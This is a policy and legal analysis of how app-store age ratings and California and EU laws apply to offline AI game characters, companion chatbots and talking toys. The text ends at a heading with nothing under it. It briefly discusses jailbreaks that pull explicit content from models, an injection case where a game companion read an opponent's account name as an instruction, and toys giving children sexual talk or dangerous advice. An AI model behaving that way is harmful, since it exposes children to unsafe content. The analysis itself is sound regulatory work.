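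Apple's App Store uses its own age ratings instead of IARC or PEGI ratings. The developer declares the kinds of sensitive content in an app and how often they appear, and Apple calculates a rating from 4+ to 18+. The developer can choose a higher rating than the calculated one, as Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* explains, but not a lower one.

Apple tells developers to consider AI output when they answer its age-rating questions. It announced new rating categories on 24 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls*. In an e-mail quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple asked developers to consider every feature, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when they judge how often sensitive content appears. Developers who had not answered the new questions by 31 January 2026 could not update their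 apps until they did.

Since 16 November 2026, Apple has also required developers to declare whether an app includes dating features or a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic content. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* extends this to any persistent character that does so, "whether scripted or generated", and an app that includes one gets an 18+ rating. All apps must have the declaration by 12 January 2027, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

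That deadline matters for the offline companions Layla and Wraith.Chat, which have carried 4+ ratings while advertising no censorship or no restrictions. If their characters hold romantic conversations, a truthful answer will move them from the lowest rating to the highest. But Apple still relies on developers to answer truthfully, and a developer might argue that the app is a general chat program and that any romance comes from the customer.

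The companion question is clearer than Apple's older ones because it concerns what a character does with the user, so a developer can answer it without listing any lines. Other definitions leave gaps. Apple defines "Messaging and Chat" as users communicating with one another, which excludes a conversation with software. In Kids category apps, Apple requires people to review every advertisement for age appropriateness, but the same guidance doesn't require this for lines that a character generates.

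Google announced a separate policy on AI content in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). Google's *AI-Generated Content* requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent material that Google Play prohibits, such as anything that facilitates child abuse. They must also let users report offensive output to the developer from within the app, and Google says developers should use those reports to improve their filters.

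Google's policy covers much more than Steam's guardrail requirement. Its examples of violations include content that encourages self-harm or dangerous activities, even if that content is legal. Miko 3's advice about the roof would clearly count as a violation if it came from an Android app. Google also prohibits AI apps intended mainly for sexual gratification.

The policy is less clear about which games it covers. Google applies it to text chatbots where the conversation is "a central feature of the app", and exempts some limited uses, such as productivity apps that suggest e-mail drafts. A detective game in which players question AI suspects seems to be covered. A long adventure with one AI shopkeeper might not be, though Google says its list of covered apps is not exhaustive. Adding a report button takes little work, so a studio that is unsure whether its game is covered would be unwise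 to leave it out.

### An innkeeper on four forms

Suppose a small studio makes an offline, single-player fantasy game for PCs and phones. Writers have scripted everything except an innkeeper, who runs on a small language model shipped with the game and answers whatever the player types. He pours ale, grumbles about wolves and passes on rumours of bandits. The studio wants 12-year-olds to be able to play.

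| Form | What the studio declares | What a reviewer can test | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam survey | Live-generated dialogue, guardrails against illegal output, mature content | The innkeeper in the submitted build | Valve may investigate and remove the game |
| IARC questionnaire | Ale, fighting and any bad language | Usually nothing before release | A rating body may test the game and change the rating |
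| Apple's questions | How often sensitive content appears, and any romance with a character | The innkeeper in the submitted version | Apple may remove an app that breaks its rules |
| Google's AI policy | That the game generates content, with a report button inside it | The button, and a sample of replies | The report goes to the studio |

The ale matters more to the rating than the wolves do. On Apple's scale, infrequent references to alcohol lead to a 13+ rating and frequent ones to 18+. A scripted innkeeper might mention ale twice in the whole game, but a generative one may offer it in every greeting, and the studio cannot say how often it will come up because the player decides how long to stay at the bar. Apple does not give a number that separates "infrequent" from "frequent". The studio could run a few hundred test conversations and count the references, or it could have the innkeeper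 serve something non-alcoholic.

Swearing raises a different problem, because the studio can't guarantee how strong the model's language will be. If the innkeeper swears once in 1,000 replies, that is surely infrequent on Apple's scale, which allows a 9+ rating. PEGI's 12 rating, however, depends on the strength of the language, and any bad language must be milder than sexual expletives. A writer who wanted a 12 would choose one mild word and know that the game contained no others. The model might also choose a mild word, or it might choose a slur that would put the game in a much higher category.

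A sensible middle course is for the studio to declare what players get in ordinary play, plus whatever a determined tester can get within a fixed amount of time. No rating body appears to have set such a standard. Declaring the worst thing the model could write would be too strict. A jailbreak could get explicit sex out of many models, and Apple will not publish an app with graphic sexual content at any age rating, so games with free-talking characters that use those models could not be sold in the App Store. Declaring only what a character is supposed to say would be too lenient, because every character is supposed to behave appropriately.

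Romance needs a separate test. If the innkeeper repeatedly flirts back with a player, it comes close to Apple's persistent character in romantic exchanges, and the game gets an 18+ rating. One clumsy compliment in a long game probably wouldn't lead to that rating. Training the innkeeper to turn down advances and talk only about the inn and its surroundings would avoid the rating in most cases. It would also help the studio qualify for California's exception for video-game characters.

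A human reviewer can do little to check all this. If the innkeeper swears in one of every 1,000 replies, a reviewer who exchanges 50 remarks with it has about a 5% chance of hearing a swear word (1 − 0.999^50). An automated test that sent 3,000 varied remarks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it could finish overnight on an ordinary computer.

The result would at least hold until the next update, but if the innkeeper ran on a server, as Kumma does, the studio could change it at any time. Apple prohibits developers from adding functions that were not in the version it reviewed, and Google requires them to complete a new questionnaire when a change would affect their answers. But a new model can change what a character says without adding any function, and the developer may not notice that the old answers are now wrong.

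### After the report

Suppose the innkeeper tells a 12-year-old player how many tankards it takes to get drunk. Her father reads the line and wants to complain.

On a PC, he can open the Steam overlay, but the report button there is for illegal content, and this probably isn't illegal. If he reports it anyway, Valve may find nothing to act on. He can also write to the studio or post a screenshot. ESRB says it tests games and monitors public comments, so a post that spreads widely could lead it to correct the rating.

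On an Android phone, a player can press the report button inside the game. Google requires the button to work without leaving the app but does not require a server that reads conversations. The game can therefore store the report until the phone next connects to the internet, though the studio won't receive it if the phone never does.

If the complaint does arrive, the studio can add a rule to the system prompt, extend the word list or retrain the model, and then has to test the innkeeper again. It may also have to correct its forms. Valve does not let developers edit an approved survey themselves, so they must send Steam Support a summary of the change and instructions for reaching the content. Those instructions are easy to write for a hidden room but harder for a reply that appears once in several thousand conversations. The studio then releases the corrected game as an ordinary update,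 with the delay calculated earlier.

The studio, the shop and the rating body cannot affect a copy that stays offline. A higher rating on the shop's page helps the next buyer, and removing the game stops new sales. In the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and several other countries, Google Play also blocks users it identifies as minors from acquiring games rated 18+, but that check does not apply to a game already on the phone.

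Apple goes a little further. Where the law requires it, Apple lets developers detect that an app's age rating has changed on a customer's device and ask a parent to consent again. The developer has to build this into the app before the rating changes, and the phone would presumably have to go online to get the new rating.

The father is therefore the only person who can correct the offline copy. The studio can make that easy by shipping the game with a setting that replaces the generative innkeeper with a scripted one, and a password so that his daughter can't change it back. The studio could write 50 lines for the scripted innkeeper in an afternoon. None of the four forms requires such a setting, though Apple asks whether an app has parental controls and shows the answer on the product page.

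### What the labels are worth

The first argument for disclosure is that it helps buyers choose. When Valve announced its rule, *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (GamingOnLinux, 2024) pointed out that people who wanted to avoid AI games would have a clear way to spot them. Some object to how AI companies obtained their training data, and others prefer work by people. Valve acknowledges that many artists worry about exploitation. A label lets all of them act on their views without Valve having to decide who is right.

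PEGI's briefing includes a survey of European parents whose children play games. About 80% knew the PEGI age labels, and half of those said they always followed the guidance when buying. People tend to overstate how carefully they follow advice, and PEGI has an interest in the result, but the survey still suggests that labels influence some buyers.

Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, thinks shops should drop AI labels because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production." Epic offers creators tools for making AI characters and runs a shop that competes with Steam, so Sweeney is not neutral. His argument is still serious, because if 95 games in every 100 carried the same notice, a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about any one of them.

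Borderline cases strengthen Sweeney's point. Tyler Wilde of PC Gamer disagreed with him but conceded that developers would struggle to know what counts. An artist might use an AI fill tool on a sketch that no player ever sees, or a programmer might take a few lines of code from Claude. Valve's 2026 rewrite settles most such cases by excluding work that players do not encounter. This makes the label more meaningful, but it will be of little use if AI ends up in the finished art of nearly every game, because buyers would then learn more from a label for games made without AI.

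Sweeney's objection is much weaker against the label for live-generated content, which describes how the game behaves in the customer's hands, whatever tools the studio used to make it. A parent who does not care whether AI helped to paint the inn may still care a great deal that the innkeeper will answer any question a child types. This would be true even if every studio used AI in production.

If talking characters become common, a notice that a game has one will not tell parents enough. They would also need to know whether the character keeps to the game's subjects, whether they can switch it off, and whether the studio can correct it after the sale. Developers already describe their AI features to Valve in detail, so adding the last two points would take a sentence each. A studio could tell parents where to find the off switch and still keep its word list private if it worries that publishing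 its guardrails would help people get around them.

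## California's rules for companion chatbots and AI toys

Three California laws that matter to developers of on-device models give families harmed by a game a right to sue. Shops can remove the game and rating bodies can raise its age rating, but neither step compensates the family. SB 243, the companion chatbot law, took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 867 bans the sale of toys that contain companion chatbots from 1 January 2027. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, adds duties toward children, most of which begin on 1 July 2027.

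None of these laws treats a model on the customer's device differently from one on a server, but several of their duties are much harder to meet without an internet connection.

### Who the operator is

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The law firm ZwillGen points out that the definition depends on a chatbot's capability rather than its purpose, so most general-purpose language models probably qualify. An offline companion app like Layla almost certainly does.

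The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition of a platform requires only that it let a user engage with a companion chatbot. It doesn't mention a server or an account, so it could cover a model stored on a user's phone. According to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, a company that offers a chatbot to consumers is the operator even if another company made the model, and it cannot delegate its duties to that supplier. Layla Network would therefore be responsible for Layla, rather than the maker of the open-weight model inside it. A developer who builds a companion on Apple's shared model would also be the operator, although only Apple can change that model.

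Layla also lets customers load models from elsewhere. Its developer still supplies the app customers use to talk to those models, so it probably remains the operator and is responsible for models it has never tested. Read literally, the definition of operator also covers a parent who uses OpenToys to run a talking toy from the family's computer, because the parent is making a chatbot available to a user in the state. A court would probably resist that conclusion, but SB 243 contains no exception for households.

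### Which duties work offline

| Duty under SB 243 | How an offline product could meet it |
|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled | A notice on the screen or a recorded line |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | A notice when the app or toy starts |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | A detector and a prepared reply on the device |
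| Publish details of the crisis protocol | A page on the developer's website |
| Report the number of crisis referrals each year | A counter on every device, and some way to collect the totals |

Under the crisis duty, an operator must prevent its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If the detector for such content misses a phrase that teenagers commonly use, offline copies will keep missing it. If the developer goes out of business, its offline characters will keep talking with nobody maintaining the protocol.

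A developer could reduce this problem by having the app pause open-ended conversation if it has not checked for an update in, for example, 90 days. Customers would then lose some of the offline use they paid for. The law does not clearly require this measure, since a protocol that shipped with the app and still runs may count as maintained. The law also does not require the protocol to work every time, so a single harmful reply would be evidence of a poor protocol but not automatically a violation.

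From 1 July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. A developer who sold an offline app that year without a way to count referrals cannot reconstruct the number.

Each device could count its referrals and send the total the next time it connects. If an app issued 4,000 referrals in a year, but 30% of them occurred on devices that never go online, the developer would receive a count of 2,800. It could divide by 0.7 to recover the true figure only if it knew what share was missing, which it can't observe. SB 243 requires the number of referrals and doesn't provide for an estimate.

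Even a count of crisis referrals can be sensitive. The report to the state must not include personal information, but each device's message to the developer arrives with an internet address, so a count of one could reveal that somebody in that home had talked about suicide. Every device should therefore send its count on the same schedule, including the many with a count of zero, and the developer should discard the addresses. The total will also depend on how cautious the detector is, since a toy that plays its crisis message in doubtful cases will report more referrals than one that misses half of them. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not specify any, as Davis Polk, another law firm, observes.

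### Game characters that "cannot discuss" a subject

SB 243 excludes a bot that is a feature of a video game and gives only replies related to the game. To qualify, the bot must be one that "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and that also cannot keep up a conversation about anything else outside the game. The law firm Perkins Coie reads these conditions as limits on what the bot can do.

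A character that doesn't meet the exception's conditions is a companion chatbot only if it also fits the main definition. Conversations with Epic's characters in Fortnite aren't kept after the round, so Epic could argue that the characters can't sustain a relationship. KRAFTON would find that argument harder to make if PUBG Ally stores a player's name and favourite rifle between matches, and would probably need the exception.

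Ella, the Ally character in PUBG's beta, reportedly refused to talk about anything but the game, which should help KRAFTON qualify for the exception to California's rules. But KRAFTON also trained her to direct players at risk of self-harm to professional help, and a strict reader could call that discussing self-harm. It would be perverse if a studio lost the exception because its character responded kindly instead of changing the subject. A studio can avoid the problem by having ordinary game code detect the player's remark, pause the character and display the crisis number.

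The listed subjects disqualify a character even when those subjects are part of the story. If a player asks a suspect in a murder mystery whether the victim might have killed himself, the conversation is entirely about the game, but it is also about self-harm.

The main uncertainty is how strictly a court would read "cannot". Elsewhere, SB 243 requires only "reasonable measures" to keep sexual material from minors. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that the governor vetoed, describes a ban on companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms. Legislators therefore had milder wording available. If "cannot" means that no input will ever produce the subject, hardly any character with AI-generated lines qualifies, because a jailbreak may always exist.

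The best reply is that so strict a reading would make the exception almost useless. It would cover only characters with fixed lines, few of which would count as companion chatbots anyway. A court might therefore apply the exception to a character that avoids the forbidden subjects in ordinary play and resists a serious attempt by testers to make it discuss them. No court appears to have settled the question.

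Testing alone cannot prove the stricter version. Even if 3,000 attempts to raise a forbidden subject all failed, the true success rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A developer who needs "cannot" in the strict sense should limit the product to approved lines, like the dragon that chooses from 500 recordings.

A local model is easier to examine as evidence because the studio can give a court's expert the exact file that customers received, and the expert can repeat the tests. A server-run model may have changed many times since the conversation in dispute. But owners can alter their copies of a local model. If a player rewrites the blacksmith's instructions to make him a lover, the studio can fairly argue that the character it sold could not do this. That argument is much weaker if the game comes with an editor for the system prompt.

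### New duties toward children

SB 243 gave operators three extra duties toward users they knew to be minors. They had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. A clock on the device can time the reminders. It is harder to decide whether an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, since a child may type her age into an offline app whose developer never receives it.

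GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law that replaces these duties. The law sets no delayed date for deleting them, but most of the new duties don't begin until July 2027. As the law is written, the reminders will therefore lapse for the first half of 2027.

Under the new law, an operator must either determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. A phone app can request an age bracket from the operating system. A developer without such a signal can choose to protect everyone, which works without an internet connection. But by default, this option limits every user to one hour per session and two hours a day, turns off memory between conversations, and requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest. A developer of romantic offline companions is unlikely to choose this, so it will have to check ages.

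The rule on emergencies suits local products better than early reports suggested. Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. Under the enacted text, operators can either alert a linked parent or give the child streamlined access to a crisis helpline. An app can provide that access with a button that dials 988, the US crisis line, but a toy without a phone inside can't.

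Both options apply once "the operator determines" that a threat is credible and imminent. The developer of an offline app cannot see conversations, so it makes no such determination about an individual child. If a court treats the software's assessment as the developer's, the button satisfies the rule. If not, the duty may never arise, and the developer would have fewer obligations than one who can see conversations. A separate duty to preserve records of dangerous conversations for three years also depends partly on what the operator knows.

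The words "makes available" may also favor local products. FoloToy would make Kumma's chatbot available every day that its service answered the bears. The maker of a fully local bear arguably did so only once, when it sold the toy, and might claim that duties starting in 2027 do not apply to bears sold earlier. Sending those bears an improved model could weaken that claim, because operators must assess the risks to children before they release a substantially modified chatbot. A developer might then have a legal reason not to update old copies, even though their owners need the updates.

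That risk assessment otherwise suits local models, since the developer can test the model file before shipping it. SB 1119 also requires independent audits, the first by 2029, but operators with revenue under $500 million, including most makers of offline companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

### When a family sues

Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can seek a court order, lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm sue for damages. It also lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one.

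The family would first have to show what the chatbot said. If the product runs on a server, the company may hold the transcript, and the family's lawyers can ask a court to order its release. If the product runs offline, any transcript is on the family's device, where they could have deleted or altered it, and the developer has no copy to check it against. The developer could make these records more reliable by having the app store the software version, the whole prompt and the random seed for each reply. An expert could then run the same model and see whether it produced the disputed words, though different hardware can change the output slightly.

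A developer that complies with these laws can still face claims under other laws. SB 243 expressly leaves other legal duties in place. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has proposed a model bill for chatbots in general. EPIC (2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy. The comparison suits an offline toy especially well, because the company sells a physical object with the fault already inside. The company could still argue that the harm came from words rather than a defective object, and it may blame an owner who changed the model. Terms like ToolNeuron's, which make users solely responsible for whatever they generate, are unlikely to remove duties that a statute places on the operator.

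### The four-year ban on chatbot toys

The governor signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives the final text, which is chapter 189 of the 2026 statutes. The law sets no starting date and has no urgency clause, so the ban takes effect on California's usual date, 1 January 2027. It expires on 1 January 2031. In early December 2026, Belsky's *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026) still described the ban as upcoming.

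The law prohibits anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering such a toy to a retailer. It defines a toy as "a physical product designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The age limit changed during drafting. A draft from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025), the bill's author, covered children 12 or younger, and a later version covered everyone under 18.

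Sellers who promote a toy for small children cannot avoid the ban by listing it for ages 16 to 18, as some did on Amazon, because the ban uses the word "marketed".

SB 867 has no exemption for toys that are safe, educational or able to work offline. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the exceptions in that definition carry over, but they would do little to exempt a talking teddy bear. The video-game exception applies only to games played on a screen. Another exception covers smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to provoke emotion, and most companion toys are meant to do at least one of these. A toy dragon with 500 recorded lines is more likely to fall outside the bill, particularly if it forgets each conversation, because it may not meet the definition of a companion chatbot.

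A local model arguably fits the word "includes" better than a connected one, since the chatbot is inside the toy. The legislature plainly meant to cover both, because the toys that prompted the bill, such as Kumma, used models that ran on servers. It is harder to say whether the law covers a bear sold with only a microphone and a speaker, for use with a model on the family's computer. The seller could say that the toy includes no chatbot, and a court might answer that nobody would buy the bear except to use it with one.

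Read literally, the ban has odd results. It does not cover an app that a child downloads, because an app is not a physical product, but it might cover a boxed copy of a children's game if one of the game's characters fails the video-game exception. A parent who sells a used Kumma would also break the law, though keeping one is legal. SB 867 does not require companies to switch off or repair toys they have already sold.

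### Arguments for and against the pause

Supporters mainly argue that research and safety standards have fallen behind the products. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, as warning that companion chatbots use memory and persuasion to build relationships with children who can't yet tell these from human relationships. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics adds that children may come to depend emotionally on the chatbots. Much of the evidence in the committee's analysis concerns teenagers who used chatbots on phones or computers, including two who died by suicide. Its evidence on toys comes mostly from PIRG's 2025 tests.

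The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* lists four dangers found in AI toys: sexual talk, advice on where to find dangerous objects, addictive features and risks to privacy. Running the model inside the toy would clearly help only with privacy, and would make the sexual talk and dangerous advice harder to correct after the toy is sold. Lawmakers therefore had a reasonable basis for treating local and connected toys alike, although families worried mainly about data leaks lose a good option.

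The legislature found the case persuasive. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed an earlier version, told the committee that "toy" was too broad and that vague definitions would encourage lawsuits. The final text partly addresses this by specifying a physical product. The California Retailers Association asked that shops be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. The final text has no such condition, so a shop that sells a banned toy after accepting a supplier's false description still breaks the law. Shop staff can at least test a sample by talking to it.

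Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* makes the more fundamental objection that the ban postpones the safety problem without solving it. Lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys in 2031, and careful developers in California will have lost four years to foreign competitors. The objection is strong because SB 867 does not require anyone to write a safety standard in the meantime. Kumma's improvement between PIRG's two tests also suggests that some makers can fix their toys, and the ban would apply to those toys too. But Alilo's bunny failed both tests, and a parent in a shop could not have told which maker had improved its toy.

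The committee's list of opponents in June included no toy company or toy trade group. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) reported in March that the trade group was developing voluntary AI guidelines with its members. If these include tests that outsiders can repeat on a finished toy, lawmakers could draw on them before 2031.

Technology companies have objected more to the general chatbot rules. The Daily Journal reported that TechNet, an industry group, supported the intent of SB 243 but found its definitions far too broad and its remedies "overly punitive". OpenAI, however, backed SB 1119. It can already count referrals and limit sessions on its own servers, so the new duties will be easier for it to meet than for a small developer whose app never goes online.

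## European duties to update software and answer for defects

California wrote its rules specifically for companion chatbots, while the European Union relies on broader laws about products and AI, several of which can apply to the same talking toy. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to keep connected products secure after the sale. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes them pay for harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new Toy Safety Regulation, requires that toys not endanger children's health. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

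Only the Cyber Resilience Act sets out a general duty to supply updates, and that duty concerns security. A company may therefore have to fix a security flaw that gives a stranger access to a toy, but no rule clearly requires it to update a toy that gives bad advice.

### When the duties begin

| Law | Starting date | Postponed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duty to disclose a machine | 2 August 2026 | No |
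| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | No |
| Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products such as toys | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| Toy Safety Regulation, main duties | 1 August 2030 | No |

The postponement came from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives late technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason for the delay. The law firm CMS lists toys among the products that benefit. The same package of proposals would also change EU data protection law, but those changes were still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI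 Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

An offline product can easily meet the AI Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A toy can play a recorded line when it starts, such as "I'm a toy with a computer inside", and the line will never need an update. The Act makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but relying on that exception is risky for a toymaker because it may not be obvious to a four-year-old.

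Companies must also mark AI-generated speech, text and images in a form that software can detect, which is harder when a product runs offline. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. Copies of an offline companion app that never connect to the internet for an update will keep producing unmarked text.

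### Security updates for at least five years

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It very probably covers single-player games and offline companion apps like Layla, because even if they never go online themselves, they run on devices that do. A toy bear with a language model inside but no radio or data socket probably falls outside the Act, even if it runs the same model as the app.

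For products within its scope, the Act treats local computation and the manufacturer's own servers alike. It may treat a rented model differently, because remote processing counts as part of the product only if the software was designed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. FoloToy's own cloud rules for Kumma would presumably count, but OpenAI's model might not. A toymaker that puts the model inside the toy is responsible for the security of the whole product, including the model.

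The manufacturer must deal with security flaws throughout a support period, which should match how long people can be expected to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Security updates must be free, and consumer products should normally install them automatically, though owners can turn this off. Each update must remain available for at least ten years, which helps people who return to a device after years without using it. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. A company that is closing down and can no longer meet its duties must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its customers.

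A studio that includes an open-weight model in its game must also check the model's security. If it finds a flaw in a third-party component, it must fix the flaw and tell the component's maintainer. The model's maker may have no duties under the Act if it publishes the model under a genuinely open licence and earns no money from it.

Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any "actively exploited" vulnerability to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and more detail within 72 hours. Authorities cannot fine small or very small companies, including many toymakers, for missing the 24-hour deadline.

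A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person used it in a system without the owner's permission. Bondu's website let anyone with a Google account read children's conversations, which is the kind of flaw the Act addresses. But the people who found it were researchers acting in good faith, so Bondu would have had to report it only if it had evidence that someone else had exploited it maliciously.

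### Vulnerability, defect or neither

Kumma's sexual conversations are harder to classify under the Cyber Resilience Act than Bondu's website. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". When a long conversation drifts into sexual content, nobody is exploiting anything and the software is running as the manufacturer shipped it, so the Act does not require anyone to correct the bad behaviour.

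If a stranger instead rewrote the toy's system prompt over an unsecured wireless link, the toy might say the same words, but the link would clearly be a vulnerability.

It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. Its definition of a cyber threat comes from an earlier EU law and includes any action or event that could harm a system's users. That is broad enough to cover an older boy who persuades his sister's toy bear to ignore its guardrail. The Act's preamble also mentions "adversarial attacks" as an example of vulnerabilities specific to AI.

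However, that passage concerns high-risk AI systems and attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour. A child playing with her own toy is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The Act also describes a security incident as something that threatens the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. A rude reply does not change the data, though a lawyer could argue that it affects the integrity of the function.

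The most workable reading is probably that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability when an outsider can use it against the owner. That would include an opponent's account name that PUBG Ally read as an instruction, but not a player persuading his own copy of a character to swear. On this reading, the weakness that Apple took 160 days to fix could well be a vulnerability, because apps often pass other people's text to the model. Courts will not apply the Act's main duties before December 2027, so the question will stay open for some time.

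The Act leaves other safety risks to other laws. For toys, the main one will be the Toy Safety Regulation, which covers products for play by children under 14. It excludes computer games, so it does not cover game characters, however young the players are. A toy must not endanger anyone's safety or health when children use it in a foreseeable way, such as chatting with a talking bear for an hour. It must also stay safe for as long as children can be expected to use it.

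This general requirement also seems to cover what a toy says, though that is less certain. It exists to catch hazards that no particular requirement covers, and under the preamble, manufacturers should also consider risks to mental health. A toymaker could object that, according to the preamble, the Regulation contains no particular requirements for AI hazards because toys with AI must comply with the AI Act. But that passage mentions only particular requirements, and an ordinary toy chatbot faces few requirements under the AI Act beyond disclosure.

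Offline toys are a further complication because the passage on mental health refers to "digitally connected toys", while *Toy safety*, the European Parliament's announcement of the new rules, refers more broadly to "digital toys". The difference may not matter much, because a binding article requires manufacturers of any toy covered by the AI Act to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities, and the Act still covers such a toy when it is offline.

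The AI Act would require much more of a toy that counted as high-risk. According to the Toy Safety Regulation, a toy is high-risk when an AI system is one of its safety components and the toy requires an outside assessment. A model that tells stories is not obviously a safety component, but a separate guardrail model might be, since its only purpose is to prevent harm. A toymaker could therefore take on heavier duties by adding a guardrail, which would be a perverse result.

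Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers (DataGuidance, *EU*), so the Directive applies to games and apps as well as toys.

A toy bear that describes sexual practices to a small child very likely fails this test, but the family can claim compensation only if the defect caused damage. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, counted "medically recognised harm to psychological health" as damage. Under that wording, a child might have a claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder but probably not for being upset for an evening.

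| Law | Sexual talk after a long conversation | The same talk after a stranger alters the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not a vulnerability | A vulnerability, if a flaw let the stranger in |
| Toy Safety Regulation | Probably breaks the general safety requirement | Depends on whether the interference was foreseeable |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably a defect | Probably a defect, if buyers could expect better security |
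| AI Act | Neither, but disclosure applies | Neither, unless the toy is high-risk and must resist attacks |

The Directive also makes manufacturers responsible for what they still control after the sale. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* explains that control includes being able to supply software updates, directly or through another company. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act adds that a manufacturer may be liable if a lack of security updates makes a product unsafe and someone suffers damage.

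This matters a great deal for toys that use a server, because the company can make a safe toy defective by changing the model. It matters less for a toy whose model never changes, because if it gives dangerous advice in its third year, it could have given the same advice on the day of sale. So the manufacturer can hardly avoid liability by saying that it no longer controls the toy.

### A bear sold in 2028

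Suppose a company outside the EU makes a talking bear, and an importer sells 50,000 of them in Europe in March 2028. A small language model runs on a chip inside the bear, which has no radio and no data port. In September 2030, a mother reports that the bear told her son to drape a blanket over a lamp to make his den glow. The company tests another bear and gets similar advice.

The bear went on sale before August 2030, so it had to meet the older Toy Safety Directive, not the new Regulation. That Directive also has a general safety requirement. The new Regulation's procedures for dangerous toys will apply to older toys from 1 August 2030, so by September the authorities can apply them to the bear.

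| Who | What they must do about the bear |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Correct, withdraw or recall it, and warn the authorities and customers |
| Importer | The same, and tell the manufacturer |
| Shops | Stop selling it and make sure that somebody corrects the problem |
| National authority | Investigate, set a deadline and order a recall if the companies fail to act |
| Maker of the language model | Probably nothing under toy law, but the family may be able to sue it |

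The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not apply, because the bear has no data connection. If it had a data socket, the Act would apply, and support would normally last until at least March 2033. Even then, the advice about the lamp is not a security flaw, so the company could argue that it owed customers only security updates. That argument would help it little, because toy law requires it to deal with the danger anyway.

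The AI Act's high-risk duties may not apply either, because they begin five months after the bear went on sale and the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. The Omnibus clarified how to qualify for the grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A second batch sold that autumn might also qualify if it was the same model of toy.

If the blanket catches fire and burns the boy, his family can rely on the new liability rules. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting the rules into national law, and the rules cover products sold after that date. The family has to show that the bear was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone was careless. The unchanged model inside the bear will help prove the defect.

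The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in 2028, a defence the Directive allows in most cases. This argument would be weak, because anyone in the trade could have read PIRG's 2025 report, which found that one toy explained how to light a match.

### What a recall can achieve without a connection

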